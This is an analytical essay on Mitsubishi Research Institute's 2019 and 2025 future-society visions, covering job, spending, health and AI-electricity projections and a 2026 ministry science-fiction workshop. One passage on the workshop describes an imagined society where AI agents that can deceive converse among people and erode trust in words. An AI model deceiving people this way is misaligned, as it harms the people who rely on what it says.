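# Mitsubishi Research Institute's Future Society Vision 2050 and its scenarios for AI

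## The institute and its two visions of Japan's future

Mitsubishi Research Institute, Inc. (三菱総合研究所, MRI) is a private Japanese think tank and consultancy. On 11 October 2019 it published Future Society Vision 2050 (未来社会構想2050), a long-range view of the world and Japan's place in it. Its successor, New Future Society Vision (新・未来社会構想), published on 26 May 2025, shortened the horizon to 2040 and focused on artificial intelligence. In both, MRI projects where the world is going and then argues for how Japan should respond.

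### The institute

MRI was founded on 8 May 1970. Zawya's company profile *Mitsubishi Research Institute Inc* lists its two lines of business as think-tank research and consulting, and IT services such as developing and running software. Hiroto Ishida (2023), in a *Congratulatory Address* (来賓祝辞) to another research institute, counted MRI among the private institutes in Japan's first generation of think tanks. Its shares trade on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. In its *Interim Results for the Year to September 2026* (2026年9月期 第2四半期決算短信, 2026), MRI reported sales of 72.6 billion yen for the six months to March 2026, 10.9 per cent more than a year earlier.

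Much of MRI's income comes from public bodies. In The Worldfolio's *Tackling today's needs and tomorrow's challenges* (2022), the interviewer put the public sector's share at more than 67 per cent of sales, and MRI's president, Kenji Yabuta, did not dispute the figure. Yabuta said MRI's work runs from "upstream" policy recommendations to "downstream" projects, in which MRI and its partners put solutions into practice. One of his examples was an AI chatbot that handles residents' routine enquiries for local governments. MRI therefore earns money from some of the changes it recommends, and in both visions it recommends a good deal of digital technology. I would not dismiss the visions for that reason, but the evidence behind each recommendation matters more than it would if MRI had nothing to sell.

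In both visions, MRI's goal for Japan is a "rich and sustainable" society (豊かで持続可能な社会). Its corporate mission, as stated in its *Interim Results for the Year to September 2025* (2025年9月期第2四半期決算短信), is also to create a rich and sustainable future together with others.

### Foresight, scenarios and backcasting

Foresight is the organised study of possible and desirable futures, meant to inform decisions now. The Japanese state also does this, through a research institute of the science ministry that runs a national foresight survey every five years. Kyakkan Nippon's *A Forecast of Society in 2050* (融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測, 2026) describes the four parts of the latest survey: a scan for early signs of change, a study of the futures that young people and other citizens want, a Delphi survey (repeated rounds of questions to experts) and a scenario study.

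A scenario describes in detail one way the future could go under stated assumptions, without predicting that it will. Backcasting starts from a desired future and reasons back to what people must do today. The science ministry's *Forecasting the Future through Science and Technology* (科学技術による未来予測の取組, 2020) contrasts it with forecasting, which starts from present conditions and works forward according to what looks feasible. MRI uses the term in the same sense. Its *Survey of Awareness of Social Problems* (社会課題意識に関する調査結果報告, 2025) classed diversity and career development as "backcasting-type" problems, which people tackle by working back from a goal, and found that the public gave such problems less weight than urgent ones that affect them directly.

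Japanese officials also distinguish a scenario from a vision. *The Outlook for 2040* (2040年の将来見通し, 2025), by the economy ministry's Industrial Structure Division, describes a vision as a picture of what ought to be, with a break between it and the present. It presents its own outlook as a scenario that Japan could reach by continuing policies already under way. MRI's use of "vision" for its own work fits the division's definition.

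### The 2019 vision

MRI's 2019 vision is separate from two similarly titled works by Hiroshi Komiyama, who has been MRI's chairman since April 2009, according to Nikkei Business's *The Key to a Sustainable Future Is Space Technology* (宇宙を知るほど、地球が見えてくる). His "Vision 2050", published in 1999, is a plan for the world to recycle its materials, triple its energy efficiency and double its renewable energy. Komiyama and Yamada's *New Vision 2050* returns to those questions of resources and energy.

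MRI built the 2019 vision in three steps, which a later set of MRI slides lays out in order: infer the world's trends up to 2050, extract five points that Japan must act on, and describe the Japan that would result. Yoko Takeda, then MRI's chief economist, explained the contents to a government committee in January 2020. Takeda (2020), in *Outline of Future Society Vision 2050* (「未来社会構想2050」の概要), gave six trends:

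- A digital economic sphere emerges. Digital currencies and the business tied to them spread around the world, and the sphere grows fast because physical limits do not hold it back.
- No country is hegemon. The United States, China and India together produce half of world GDP, but none of them dominates, partly because so much activity has moved into the digital sphere.
- A circular economy cuts carbon. Small local energy systems become practical, renewables take the central place in supply, and recycling and substitute materials spread.
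- Government changes its role. It has to run existing services as efficiently as it possibly can, while its work grows in international rule-making, in the digital economy and in the safety net for people whom inequality hurts.
- Many communities coexist. Digital technology removes barriers of distance and language, but filter bubbles and echo chambers may deepen the divisions between political parties, religions and other groups.
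- Technology changes the course of lives. People have more free time and more years in good health, and they measure a good life in more varied ways.

MRI treated the first trend as the base for the other five. It included artificial intelligence under these trends, as one of the technologies that change work and cut the cost of living, rather than as a trend of its own.

Takeda then described what would happen if Japan responded passively to these trends. The country would fall further behind in digital technology and become less competitive. Its presence abroad would fade, and it could no longer present itself as the first to solve the problems of ageing. Regions would become insular and stagnate, and gaps in income and education would become entrenched. People would have more free time but would not use it to retrain, so their quality of life would fall. Reform of public finance and social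 security would stall until neither was sustainable. Most of these problems already existed in Japan in 2019, which makes the passive scenario easy to believe but rather hard to test.

Five things would lead Japan to the other future. The first is to use its national strengths to contribute to the world. Takeda grouped these strengths under craftsmanship (匠), beauty (美) and harmony (和), and they include neutral diplomacy, a stable society with relatively small inequalities, and obsessive attention to quality. The second is to create new value by combining digital technology with physical goods and services. Examples include wearable devices that detect early signs of chronic disease, farms that run without workers, and sensors that show when a bridge or pipe needs repair.

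MRI went into more detail on the third point, the management of regions. A prefectural capital or other core city would run the zone around it and decide how to divide resources there. Municipalities with something to sell to outsiders, such as tourism, food or manufacturing, would specialise in it; MRI called them "one-skill" towns (一芸市町村). Places without such a source of income would become self-reliant "Lohas" areas, after the English phrase "lifestyles of health and sustainability". In support, MRI estimated from a July 2019 survey of 5,000 people that 18.4 million people would live in prefectural capitals and core cities in 2050, compared with an official projection of 13.1 million for 2045. The two figures differ by more than five million, but they are for different years, and survey answers are a weaker guide to where people will live than records of actual moves.

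The fourth point is a life in one's own style, based on varied values, which MRI supported with survey figures on work, spending and use of time. The fifth is a system of public finance and social security suited to people living to 100. Takeda proposed changes to both benefits and contributions, rewards for preventing illness, and a larger role for older people in supporting society. She acknowledged that longer healthy lives would come with more expensive treatment and therefore higher medical spending.

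Mizuho Bank's *Japan in 2050* (2050年のニッポン, 2017) had already paired a "future that must not be" with a desired one and worked backward from the desired one. Contrasting a bad future with a good one is persuasive, and Takeda ended by calling the present the last chance to choose Japan's future. But the contrast leaves out the most likely cases, in which Japan carries out some reforms and not others. Her slides give no probability for either future, and they do not show which of the five points matters most if the country can manage only two or three.

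### The 2025 vision

Between the two visions, MRI studied the next fifty years for its fiftieth anniversary in 2020. The HCMI Consortium's *New Year Seminar 2022* (2022年新春セミナー) summarises the result as a proposal for technologies that extend human abilities and new kinds of community in which individuals combine their strengths. Five years after the anniversary, MRI had turned to a nearer date and more immediate problems.

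MRI explained why in the press release *New Future Society Vision* (2025). Since 2019 the world had gone through the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, efforts to cut carbon had sped up, generative AI had arrived, and advanced countries had turned towards protectionism and national self-interest. Japan's problems had changed little: a shrinking and ageing population, weaker regions, declining competitiveness and public deficits. MRI called 2040 the "near future" and offered what it called prescriptions.

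Three trends replace the earlier six. First, the international situation is unstable, and protectionist policies are spreading. Second, the move to a decarbonised, circular society continues, but countries must now reconcile it with cost and with secure supplies of energy and materials. Third, digital society advances and AI spreads through it, with a leap in productivity. Each trend clearly corresponds to one on the 2019 list, though the tone is darker. The absence of a hegemon was mainly a matter of GDP shares in 2019 and is now presented as disorder. Digital currency, which was prominent in 2019, does not appear in the release. The changing role of government is now among the remedies instead of the trends.

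The first recommendation is to make AI everyone's working partner (相棒, close to "buddy"). MRI expects this to raise productivity, improve working conditions and overcome the labour shortage. The second is to raise Japan's "digital self-sufficiency rate" (デジタル自給率), a term modelled on the self-sufficiency rate Japan publishes for food. This means concentrating investment in fields where Japan is already strong and building a domestic digital industry in selected areas. The third is to use digital technology to make public services radically more efficient, especially medical and nursing care and infrastructure. MRI has the plainest commercial interest in this third recommendation, since it sells such work to governments. The argument for it holds regardless of that interest, because with fewer workers and ageing infrastructure, Japan must either produce public services with less labour or accept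 fewer of them.

MRI gives much less space to risk. It says in the release that the risks of AI are emerging along with the gains in productivity, but doesn't name any of them there. It adds that reform must not weaken the social system, and the measures it announces to prevent this concern local communities and public finance.

Nine months earlier, in proposals separate from the vision, MRI had been more specific about two difficulties, reliability and electricity. For *Towards the Use of Trustworthy Generative AI* (信頼ある生成AIの利活用に向けて, 2024), it surveyed about 10,000 workers in five industries and found that more than half wanted to use generative AI at work but only 14.6 per cent did. It estimated that making the technology reliable would create about 21 trillion yen of added value. In *The Effect of Generative AI on Japan's Electricity Demand* (生成AIの普及が与える日本の電力需要への影響, 2024), MRI calculated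 that Japan's total computation in 2040 could reach 100,000 times its 2020 level or more, and it recommended energy-saving AI and better semiconductors. Both proposals treat the difficulty chiefly as an obstacle to wider use, and overcoming it would not settle what harm AI might do once it is widely used.

### The two forecasts of world GDP

Most of what MRI wrote in the two visions is too general to check, but its forecasts for world GDP are an exception. In 2019 MRI expected China to catch up with the United States around 2030. By 2050, it expected both countries' shares of world GDP to have fallen to between 20 and 30 per cent, India's share to be about what China's was in 2019, and Asia to account for half of the total. In 2025 MRI expected the United States and China to be roughly level in 2040, the countries of the Global South to hold a larger share, and Japan to fall to fifth place.

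The two forecasts may agree on when China catches up, so they don't establish that MRI has pushed the date back by ten years. The 2025 release gives no date for when China catches up, and if China drew level around 2030 and both countries then lost share at a similar pace, they would still be level in 2040. The expectation of what follows has probably changed. A reader in 2019 could have supposed that China would pull ahead during the 2030s, but the 2025 forecast makes that harder to suppose.

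The data also differ. Takeda's historical figures came from the World Bank, while MRI's later slides combine International Monetary Fund figures with the Maddison series, a long-run reconstruction of national incomes. The 2019 forecast makes sense only at market exchange rates, because China's economy had already passed the American one before 2019 when measured by what money buys in each country. A large swing in the dollar or the yuan could therefore move the date when China overtakes the United States by several years, even if neither country's output changed.

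The forecast that Japan will rank fifth is modest, because Japan was already fourth when MRI published the new vision. Germany had overtaken it in 2023, and only one more country, most obviously India, would need to do the same. The claim about China is bolder, and it can first be properly tested around 2030.

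## What the projections and surveys say about AI and automation

MRI used several methods to produce its figures for life inside Japan. It estimated jobs from an occupational database, industries from an input-output table, daily life from a questionnaire, and medical costs from a disease simulation. After generative AI arrived, it added studies of data traffic and electricity. The job estimate is the most directly relevant to automation, but it is also the oldest. MRI released it in July 2018, fifteen months before the 2019 vision.

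### Sorting 56 million workers by task

MRI treated each job as a bundle of tasks, following a model that the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published in 2003. The model separates routine tasks, which follow set rules, from non-routine tasks, which need judgement, creativity or adaptation. It also separates cognitive from manual tasks, which gives four groups.

To place Japanese workers in these groups, MRI needed scores for what each occupation involves. Japan had no database of such scores at the time, so MRI used O*NET, which the US Department of Labor has run online since 1998. Takeda (2019) explained the method to a labour ministry council in *Trends in Technological Innovation and Their Effects on Labour* (技術革新（AI等）の動向と労働への影響等について). O*NET scores 966 American occupations on 212 attributes. MRI selected 67 of these attributes and used principal component analysis,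 which merges many overlapping scores into a few, to place each occupation on two axes. High scores for originality, decision-making and leadership move an occupation towards the non-routine end of one axis, while high scores for physical strength, standing and safety gear move it towards the manual end of the other. MRI then matched the American occupations to the 232 in the Japanese census and counted the workers in each group.

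| Group | Examples | 2015 (millions) | 2030 forecast (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive | Doctors, teachers, systems consultants | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Non-routine manual | Nurses, police officers, firefighters | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Routine cognitive | General and accounting clerks | 18.8 | 16.5 |
| Routine manual | Drivers, cooks, care workers | 24.5 | 22.5 |

The four groups totalled 55.8 million workers in 2015, of whom 12.5 million, or 22 per cent, were in the two non-routine groups. MRI put the equivalent share at about 34 per cent in the United States and 45 per cent in Britain, and concluded that Japan was short of people for creative work.

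The percentage changes on Takeda's slide need correcting. She gave increases of 16 per cent for non-routine manual work and 10 per cent for non-routine cognitive work, and falls of 14 per cent for routine cognitive work and 9 per cent for routine manual work. Those percentages fit the headcounts only if MRI divided the changes by the 2030 totals. Measured from 2015 in the usual way, the increases are 20 and 11 per cent and the falls are 12 and 8 per cent, so the slide slightly overstates the decline in routine work that MRI forecast.

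In *Human Resources Strategy for the Great Job Mismatch* (2019) (職の大ミスマッチ時代を乗り越える人材戦略), MRI drew on fifteen scenarios of how technology could change particular industries, such as self-driving vehicles or unmanned construction, for its 2030 forecast. It estimated that automation would remove 7.3 million jobs by 2030 and that new technology would create 4.0 million. MRI also expected the supply of workers to shrink by 2.9 million, leaving a surplus of roughly 400,000 people compared with 2015. It considered mismatch a much bigger problem, projecting a shortage of 1.7 million professionals and surpluses of 1.2 million clerical workers and 900,000 production workers. MRI expected white-collar reorganisation alone to eliminate 2.1 million jobs and add nothing to GDP.

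The 22 per cent figure is easy to overinterpret because it counts people by occupation. An accounting clerk who spends a third of the week sorting out unusual cases still counts as a routine worker. "Routine" here means a low score for things like originality and leadership, so the group includes care workers, though few of them would describe their day as following set rules. MRI seems to have noticed the problem, because it forecast that care jobs would grow while other routine work declined.

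Using American scores is another weakness, because it assumes that clerks in Osaka and Ohio do the same work and limits the international comparison to differences in the mix of occupations. Japan's labour ministry opened its own version of O*NET in March 2020, too late for the 2019 vision. Komatsu and Mugiyama (2021), in *The Potential for Applied Research Using Numerical Data from Japan's O-NET* (日本版O-NETの数値情報を使用した応用研究の可能性), combined it with census data for 1990 to 2015. They found that non-routine analytical and interactive tasks had grown since 2005 while physical tasks had declined, which supports the general direction of MRI's forecast. But routine cognitive tasks had stayed flat over the same period. Although their task index and MRI's headcount measure different things, MRI was forecasting that routine office work would lose an eighth of its workers in fifteen years, after a decade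 of little change.

### Where the money goes

To project changes in industries, MRI built a "future input-output table" (未来の産業連関表), which records what each industry buys from and sells to the others. In the standard version, output satisfies x = Ax + f, where x lists each industry's output, A the inputs each industry needs per yen of output, and f the purchases of final buyers such as households. An analyst changes A or f, solves for the new x, and subtracts the cost of inputs to find each industry's value added. MRI started from the Cabinet Office's table, set its own assumptions about how supply and demand would change, and compared 2050 with 2017.

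Takeda reported that "other personal services" would gain the most, 13 trillion yen, through new offerings in health, hobbies and learning. Restaurants would gain 8 trillion, communications and internet services 6 trillion, and entertainment 5 trillion. Retail would lose 13 trillion yen, wholesale 6 trillion and housing rents 4 trillion, with smaller losses for cars and petroleum products.

Much of this follows directly from MRI's assumptions. Shops and wholesalers shrink because MRI assumed that producers would increasingly sell directly to consumers. The table can be used to estimate the size of this effect and which other industries it would reach, but not to show that direct selling will spread that far. Takeda listed the forces behind the changes, including ageing, decarbonisation and new forms of transport, but did not publish the coefficients, so outsiders cannot test a milder version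 of the retail assumption.

MRI expected the share of household spending that goes on necessities to fall from 65 per cent in 2015 to 50 per cent in 2050. Robots and AI would make retail, cooking, driving and care cheaper, sharing would save on parking and insurance, and online life would reduce the need for shops, offices and homes near city centres. People would spend the savings on things they value more. One of Takeda's examples is care in which a robot does the lifting and a human carer provides the conversation.

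The share of spending that goes on necessities doesn't by itself show how much cheaper life would have to become, because that also depends on what happens to the rest of the budget. If a household spends 100 yen, 65 of it on necessities, and its total spending stays the same, necessities must fall by 15 yen, or 23 per cent, to make up half the budget. If its spending on everything else stays the same instead, necessities must fall by 30 yen, or 46 per cent.

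If service by people becomes a premium good, poorer households may have to settle for robot carers, and an average budget share would not show this difference. The idea of human service as a premium good is also hard to reconcile with the job estimate, because many of the people who would provide it are the cooks and care workers whose work MRI counted as routine. Both can be true if customers start paying much more for the human part of those jobs, but MRI would need to show why they would.

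### What people wanted in 2019

The July 2019 survey of 5,000 people, which MRI also used to project where people would live, asked respondents how they spent their day and how they would like to spend it once digital technology had advanced. They spent 7.0 hours on work and commuting and wanted to spend 5.5. They wanted to cut housework and family care from 2.0 hours to 1.7. Of the 1.8 hours this would free, they would spend 1.1 on hobbies, travel and social activities, 0.6 on sleep, and the remaining few minutes on meals and personal care. Time for television, newspapers and social media would stay at 2.6 hours.

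Respondents described what they wanted, but did not have to say what income they would give up for a shorter day or whether their employer would agree to it. None of the six categories was study, so the survey has little bearing on MRI's worry that people would gain free time and fail to retrain.

MRI asked whether people would use physical space, digital space or a mixture for three kinds of activity. The share choosing digital space or a mixture was 52 per cent for consumption, 66 per cent for work and 69 per cent for pay, payments and investment. Takeda presented this as a finding that 50 to 70 per cent of economic activity would use digital space in 2050. But the percentages appear to count respondents rather than economic activity, so someone who expects to do a little work online counts as much as someone who expects to do all of it. Ordering food or clothes over the internet was enough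 to count as a mixture, and plenty of people already did that in 2019. The result is a plausible measure of how comfortable people were with digital life, but very weak evidence of the size of the digital economy thirty years later.

### The price of longer healthy lives

Health is the only area where MRI compared two futures for the same year and quantified the difference. It modelled illness, death rates and quality of life disease by disease, and expressed the result in quality-adjusted years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. On this measure, healthy life expectancy would rise from 73.1 years in 2015 to 80.0 in 2050 if medical technology advanced. Total life expectancy would rise from 83.2 to 88.5, so the gap between the two would narrow from 10.1 years to 8.5. These figures are not comparable with the government's official healthy life expectancy, which is calculated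 differently.

Takeda put the publicly funded part of medical benefits at 16 trillion yen in 2015, or 3.0 per cent of GDP. If present trends continued, it would reach 42 trillion yen in 2050, or 5.3 per cent. If people stayed healthy for longer, it would reach 55 trillion, or 6.8 per cent, because the treatments that keep people well are expensive.

Two-thirds of the increase, 26 of the 39 trillion yen, happens even without the medical advances, so holding back new treatments would not fix the public finances. Dividing the benefits by their GDP shares gives a GDP of about 800 trillion yen in both futures. MRI appears to have used one GDP forecast for both and assumed no extra work from the healthier population, although it estimated separately that many more older people would be fit enough to take part in society. If some of them held jobs, their output and taxes would offset part of the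 extra 13 trillion yen. The comparison is still the most useful quantitative work in the 2019 vision because it estimates the cost of something MRI recommends.

### Data traffic and electricity

After 2019, MRI turned to the infrastructure and electricity that digital technology needs. In *A New Communications Infrastructure for the Information Explosion* (2023) (情報爆発を支える新たな情報通信基盤の確立策を提言), it projected that Japan's data traffic could reach 348 times its 2020 level by 2040, or growth of about 34 per cent a year. The increase would come from self-driving cars, virtual worlds and generative AI. About 70 per cent of the data, such as video from vehicles and security cameras, could stay in the region that produced it, so MRI argued for spreading data centres around the country. It also warned that running some two million mobile base stations would cost around 10 trillion yen a year, more than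 the industry could be expected to invest. If policies did not change, the communications industry would use about 73 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2040, nine times as much as in 2020.

Eleven months later, MRI's study of generative AI and electricity gave much larger numbers. In one scenario, computation could rise 100,000-fold by 2040 because people use the largest models for everything. These models would use trillions or tens of trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for each answer. In another scenario, people match the size of the model to the job, and data-centre computation rises about 8,000-fold, one-fourteenth as much. MRI also considered a future of mostly small models, with tens of billions of parameters.

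Chips make just as much difference. MRI expected denser circuits, better packaging, optical connections and specialised AI chips to raise efficiency by up to 60,000 times by 2040, or about 600 times for uses that specialised chips do not suit. By a rough calculation, if computation rises 100,000-fold, electricity use would less than double with a 60,000-fold efficiency gain but rise about 170-fold with a 600-fold gain. In MRI's more detailed model, more efficient AI chips alone would also make a large difference, saving about 300 terawatt-hours in 2040, four times the communications industry's entire consumption in the 2023 projection. The two studies define the industry differently, which explains some of the gap, though probably not most of it.

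MRI calculated that smaller models or better chips alone could cut the sector's electricity demand to less than half of the highest case, and that combining them could cut it to less than a tenth. These estimates are useful for deciding what to fund, but they are very imprecise as a forecast of demand. The scenarios differ in the size of the models people choose, so they don't show how much more AI people would use if it became cheap to run.

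### Does routine work go first?

In 2019 MRI predicted that specialised AI would start taking over routine office work in the early 2020s, and that robots would start taking over manual work later in the decade. It called non-routine work the only "blue ocean", a business term for a market without competitors. But it added that some people in creative jobs would lose out too, and that most occupations would survive with a different mix of tasks.

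The order has held up better for manual work than for creative work. MRI put engineers and researchers in the non-routine cognitive group, which it expected to be safest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long human testers need for the tasks that models can complete. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, has driven gains in coding and mathematics.

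The models METR tested did much worse on tasks where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Whether someone can quickly check the result may therefore be a better dividing line than MRI's. Developers can train a model repeatedly on a program that either passes its tests or fails, but they have no comparable signal for whether a research topic is a good choice. Plenty of non-routine work can be checked quickly.

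Estimates for individual occupations suggest the same thing. An analyst interviewed in *Recruit College Management* (2026) (リクルート カレッジマネジメント), a magazine on higher education, said that AI could perform 9 of a computer systems analyst's 23 tasks, and that those 9 take up half of the working hours. For an IT project manager the figure was 6 per cent, because so much of the job is dealing with people. MRI's 2019 map places systems consultants firmly among the non-routine cognitive workers, and project managers surely belong there too. A method that puts both in one group misses this large difference in their exposure to AI.

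The same analyst said that a 2023 estimate had left out AI agents and advances in robotics, and that the newest one, which includes them, shows a surplus of workers in 2040. If that is right, it weakens the case for AI in MRI's 2025 vision, which presents AI as a partner that will overcome a labour shortage. A country with too many workers whose skills are out of date needs retraining and income support more urgently than labour-saving tools. MRI's own job estimate had already pointed to a small overall surplus by 2030.

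For the 2025 vision, MRI used O*NET again to chart the tasks whose time digital technology could cut by at least half. Its slide shows a wide range of work, with each task's bubble sized by the number of people who do it, but gives no total for the hours saved. As a rough check, Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Government Staff Report on the Generative AI System Gennai* (政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足, 2026) describes a survey of 6,439 Japanese officials, from which the Digital Agency estimated an average saving of 1.83 hours per person a week, less than 5 per cent of a working week. This is consistent with MRI's chart, since halving the time for tasks that take 3.7 hours a week would save about that much, but it shows that halving the time for some tasks can save only a small share of a job's total hours.

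AI use also varies widely by industry. *Government AI Panel Presents a Draft Picture of 2030* (政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示, Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026) reports industry figures that officials presented to the panel on 26 October 2026. The figures came from a July 2025 survey of 96,156 workers and included workplaces that were only testing generative AI or leaving it to volunteers. The rate was 46.8 per cent in information and communications, 38.5 per cent in finance, 12.4 per cent in logistics and transport, and 8.9 per cent in medicine, care and welfare.

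These rates have probably risen since. In the communications ministry's 2026 white paper, 68.9 per cent of respondents in Japan said their company had a policy of using generative AI, up from 49.7 per cent a year earlier but still fewer than in the United States, Germany or China. A company policy is weaker evidence of adoption than actual use, however. The gap between industries may also last. *How Small Firms Used Generative AI in Its Early Phase* (生成AI導入初期における中小企業の利用行動; Konishi and Kubo, 2026) uses accounting-software data to trace small firms' payments for AI services from 2022 to 2025. Firms in different industries began paying at about the same time, but how far use then spread depended mainly on the industry and on the digital tools its firms already had.

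Low use of AI in care and logistics fits MRI's expectation that manual work would change later. It is still a problem for the 2025 vision, because these industries have some of the worst labour shortages. A language model can draft a nurse's records, the example officials gave the panel for medicine in 2030, but it can't lift a patient or unload a lorry. The officials' paper also raised the idea of a short-term plan, by the end of 2026, to spread AI in care, transport and construction.

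## Science fiction as a way to study people and machines

Atsuya Fujimoto, a group leader at MRI, uses what he calls science-fiction thinking (SF思考), in which people invent words, characters and stories to work out what a future society would be like to live in. The projections in MRI's visions instead carry trends and assumptions forward to a chosen year. In March 2026 Fujimoto proposed a science-fiction thinking workshop to the study group on people and digital technology around 2050, of which he was a member. The group held the workshop in June, and the communications ministry published the results.

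### Why write stories

Fujimoto (2026), in *How to Proceed with the Study of Future Society* (未来社会検討の進め方), explained that the method borrows science-fiction writers' way of thinking to describe futures that break with the present but remain believable. He uses the stories to start people thinking, not to predict the future. He expects such breaks because values change sooner than people think they will. His examples are unstaffed checkouts, dating apps and asking an AI for advice about love.

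He gave another reason in Nikkei Business's *Reading the Source of Humanness through Embodied Knowledge* (「身体知」で読み解く 人間らしさの源泉, 2026), a feature that MRI sponsored. While working on a picture of society in 2070, he had read many old forecasts and found that most were wrong. He concluded that people make the future rather than guess it, and that a feasible future is not always a desirable one. His example was the manga *Ghost in the Shell*, which inspired engineers to try to build what it depicted. One of them was Masahiko Inami of the University of Tokyo, who worked on optical camouflage.

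Fiction can steer research, but a list of engineers it inspired leaves out the fictional machines that nobody tried to build. If most old forecasts failed, that is also a reason to doubt MRI's own tables for 2050.

Fujimoto set out the approach in a book, also called *SF思考*, published by Diamond. The approach is close to science-fiction prototyping, which Osawa's *Feasibility Study for SF Prototyping to Promote Responsible Research and Innovation* defines as a workshop method in which experts and writers create a story together and build a shared vision from it. Hitachi, introducing a conversation with Osawa, traced Japanese business interest in the idea to a book he co-wrote in June 2021. None of the study group's eleven members was a novelist, and its workshop produced the parts of a story, but nobody wrote the story itself.

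### The twelve tasks

Fujimoto planned a three-hour session: 20 minutes of briefing, two and a half hours of work in teams of about five, and 10 minutes to compare results. He split the teams' work into twelve timed tasks.

In the first three, which take 15 minutes each, participants devise a service. They first combine a word from their own field with a digital technology to coin a new word. Then they describe a service the word could name, who would use it, and what is good and bad about it. Finally, they list the technologies and side businesses the service would need and consider whether it is feasible.

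Fujimoto gave the example of a "furashibo agent" (フラシーボ・エージェント), apparently a play on "placebo", an AI agent that uses biosensors and conversation logs to predict when a person's mood is about to drop and praises them before it does. It praises small things, such as getting up, arriving on time or eating breakfast, to keep the person's self-esteem steady. Its main users would be sensitive people whose jobs expose them to clients or hostility, such as some counsellors and staff who check negative posts on social media. It could also support carers.

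The form has a space for problems as well as benefits, but Fujimoto entered only benefits. Some problems are obvious. The agent has to monitor a person's body and conversations all day. If it praises people whenever they feel low, they can't learn from the praise how well they did. An employer could also give workers the agent instead of reducing the harm their job does.

In the next two tasks, ten minutes each, the team considers new industries and the good and bad effects on existing ones. Fujimoto's sample stops before this point, but a team continuing it might expect sensor makers to gain and ask whether counsellors would lose clients. Next, the team invents several characters, has them mutter about how daily life has changed, and interviews them about why the new service caught on. A social media checker of 2050 might complain that she can no longer tell when she has done good work.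 The team then quantifies the change in the form "the rate of X rises to Y per cent" and gives the society a title.

The last 20 minutes go to the social problems that technology has solved and the new ones it has caused, including crime and harm to vulnerable people. If a team divides the time evenly, the new problems get ten minutes out of 145, which is too little given what the method is good at.

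### What the members asked about scope

The ministry's minutes of the first meeting, on 10 March, record several questions about the exercise's scope. Miyata, an engineering professor, asked how to keep a short discussion focused. The organisers planned to use the talks from the first three meetings as common ground and narrow the discussion to three or four everyday services. Tsuji, the deputy chair, asked why industry was included, and the organisers replied that describing a whole society meant including changes in industries and occupations. Ikegai, a law professor, asked whether to include nanotechnology, biotechnology, space and even new analogue technologies. The organisers set no limit for the time being.

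Another law professor, Kozuka, asked whether to discuss Japan alone or global factors too. The organisers chose Japan, saying it is difficult to discuss countries one does not know well. Oyama, a researcher at a national institute, wanted the group to describe how society might look once it had overcome the harms, but the organisers limited the workshop to listing the harms because time was short.

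Noda, from the advertising company Hakuhodo, pointed out that combinations of age, region and so on could produce endless characters. The organisers proposed a balanced set of them, because the same change may be good for people of one age or sex and bad for others. This is an advantage over MRI's spending projection, which describes only an average household.

The plan also excluded legal institutions from the workshop. Kozuka said he considered this separate from imagining digital technology in the courts, and one group later imagined a courtroom. But both groups invented new rights, and without legal institutions they were not prompted to work out who would grant those rights or what would happen when someone violated them.

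### Two societies from one afternoon

The eight members who attended on 16 June 2026 were six academics, Noda and Fujimoto. The secretariat's briefing paper summarised the ten talks they had heard over the previous three meetings. They voted on which of their coined words to develop and then split into two groups. Group A took "cyber reverse-import garden expo", "wearable geopolitics" and "the smiling unreliable narrator". Group B took "basic income for humanness", "the right to forget tacit knowledge" and "privacy protection that connects".

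Several of these words probably came from the talks. Oyama said that the physical world would "reverse-import" culture from cyberspace. The economist Tomohiro Inoue argued that AI would leave many people without work and make something like a basic income necessary. A speaker from Hitachi wanted to capture skilled workers' tacit knowledge in AI, and Group B reversed this idea by imagining people who wanted to get rid of their tacit knowledge.

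The workshop minutes describe Group A's society as one in which people and animals carry implanted chips. AI agents that can deceive converse alongside humans, so people trust words less and rely on chip records to judge who is trustworthy. The records make it easy to find friends and assess strangers, and they reduce loneliness. They also fix people in social classes according to their trust level, while most people lose interest in class, violence and war.

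Judges in this society re-experience a crime from recorded actions and states of mind, while AI shields them from the full impact of a victim's memories. In its results, Group A expected wrongful verdicts to become extremely rare, but also expected that, if people could falsify memories, the side that paid for the better reconstruction would win. The second expectation is more interesting because it shows how a technology for establishing facts could favour the rich.

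To counter all this, the group imagined an umbrella-like shelter that unfolds and blocks every signal, protecting the person inside from monitoring and memory tampering. Criminals could use it too. One of the group's titles for the result described a society that guarantees the right to resist chips, and another described a society where it is all right to run away.

Group B imagined a gentler world. Its basic income covers social and cultural needs as well as financial ones, and includes AI avatars to keep isolated people company, so failure is less damaging and more people try things. A supplement lets people forget tacit knowledge, such as a trauma, an artist's habits, or movements that no longer suit a body after surgery. A third party records conversations in the background to deter harassment, so people can chat without fear. The group called this a "tea-break society".

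Constant recording seems at least as likely to end casual conversation as to protect it. Group B acknowledged that people might fear being recorded and that others could use their words against them. Someone who mentioned an idea over tea might also lose it, since any listener could use AI to turn it into a product at once.

Neither group's published results contain the figures that Fujimoto's ninth task called for. Most of the characters have become general types, such as older people who can keep working or busy employees who find friends through a matching service. Even so, eight people named more than a dozen harms from digital technology in an afternoon, far more than MRI named in its press release for the 2025 vision. Some of these harms, such as indifference to war, are changes in what people care about, which would not appear in a table of jobs or household spending.

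### The ten forks

In August the ministry's secretariat turned the discussion into ten forks, each with two directions society could take and some questions for further study. Its *Summary of the Workshop Discussion at the Fourth Meeting* (第4回会合におけるワークショップの議論（まとめ）, 2026) lists them as follows.

| Issue | Desired direction | Direction to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and humanness | Digital technology secures a human life and lets people take on challenges | Only economic support counts |
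| Trust in AI | People can use AI agents as reliable tools | People cannot trust AI |
| Use of AI | Use suits a person's age and development | People depend on AI and do not learn to think for themselves |
| Geopolitics | Stable access to the latest technology | The balance of power restricts access |
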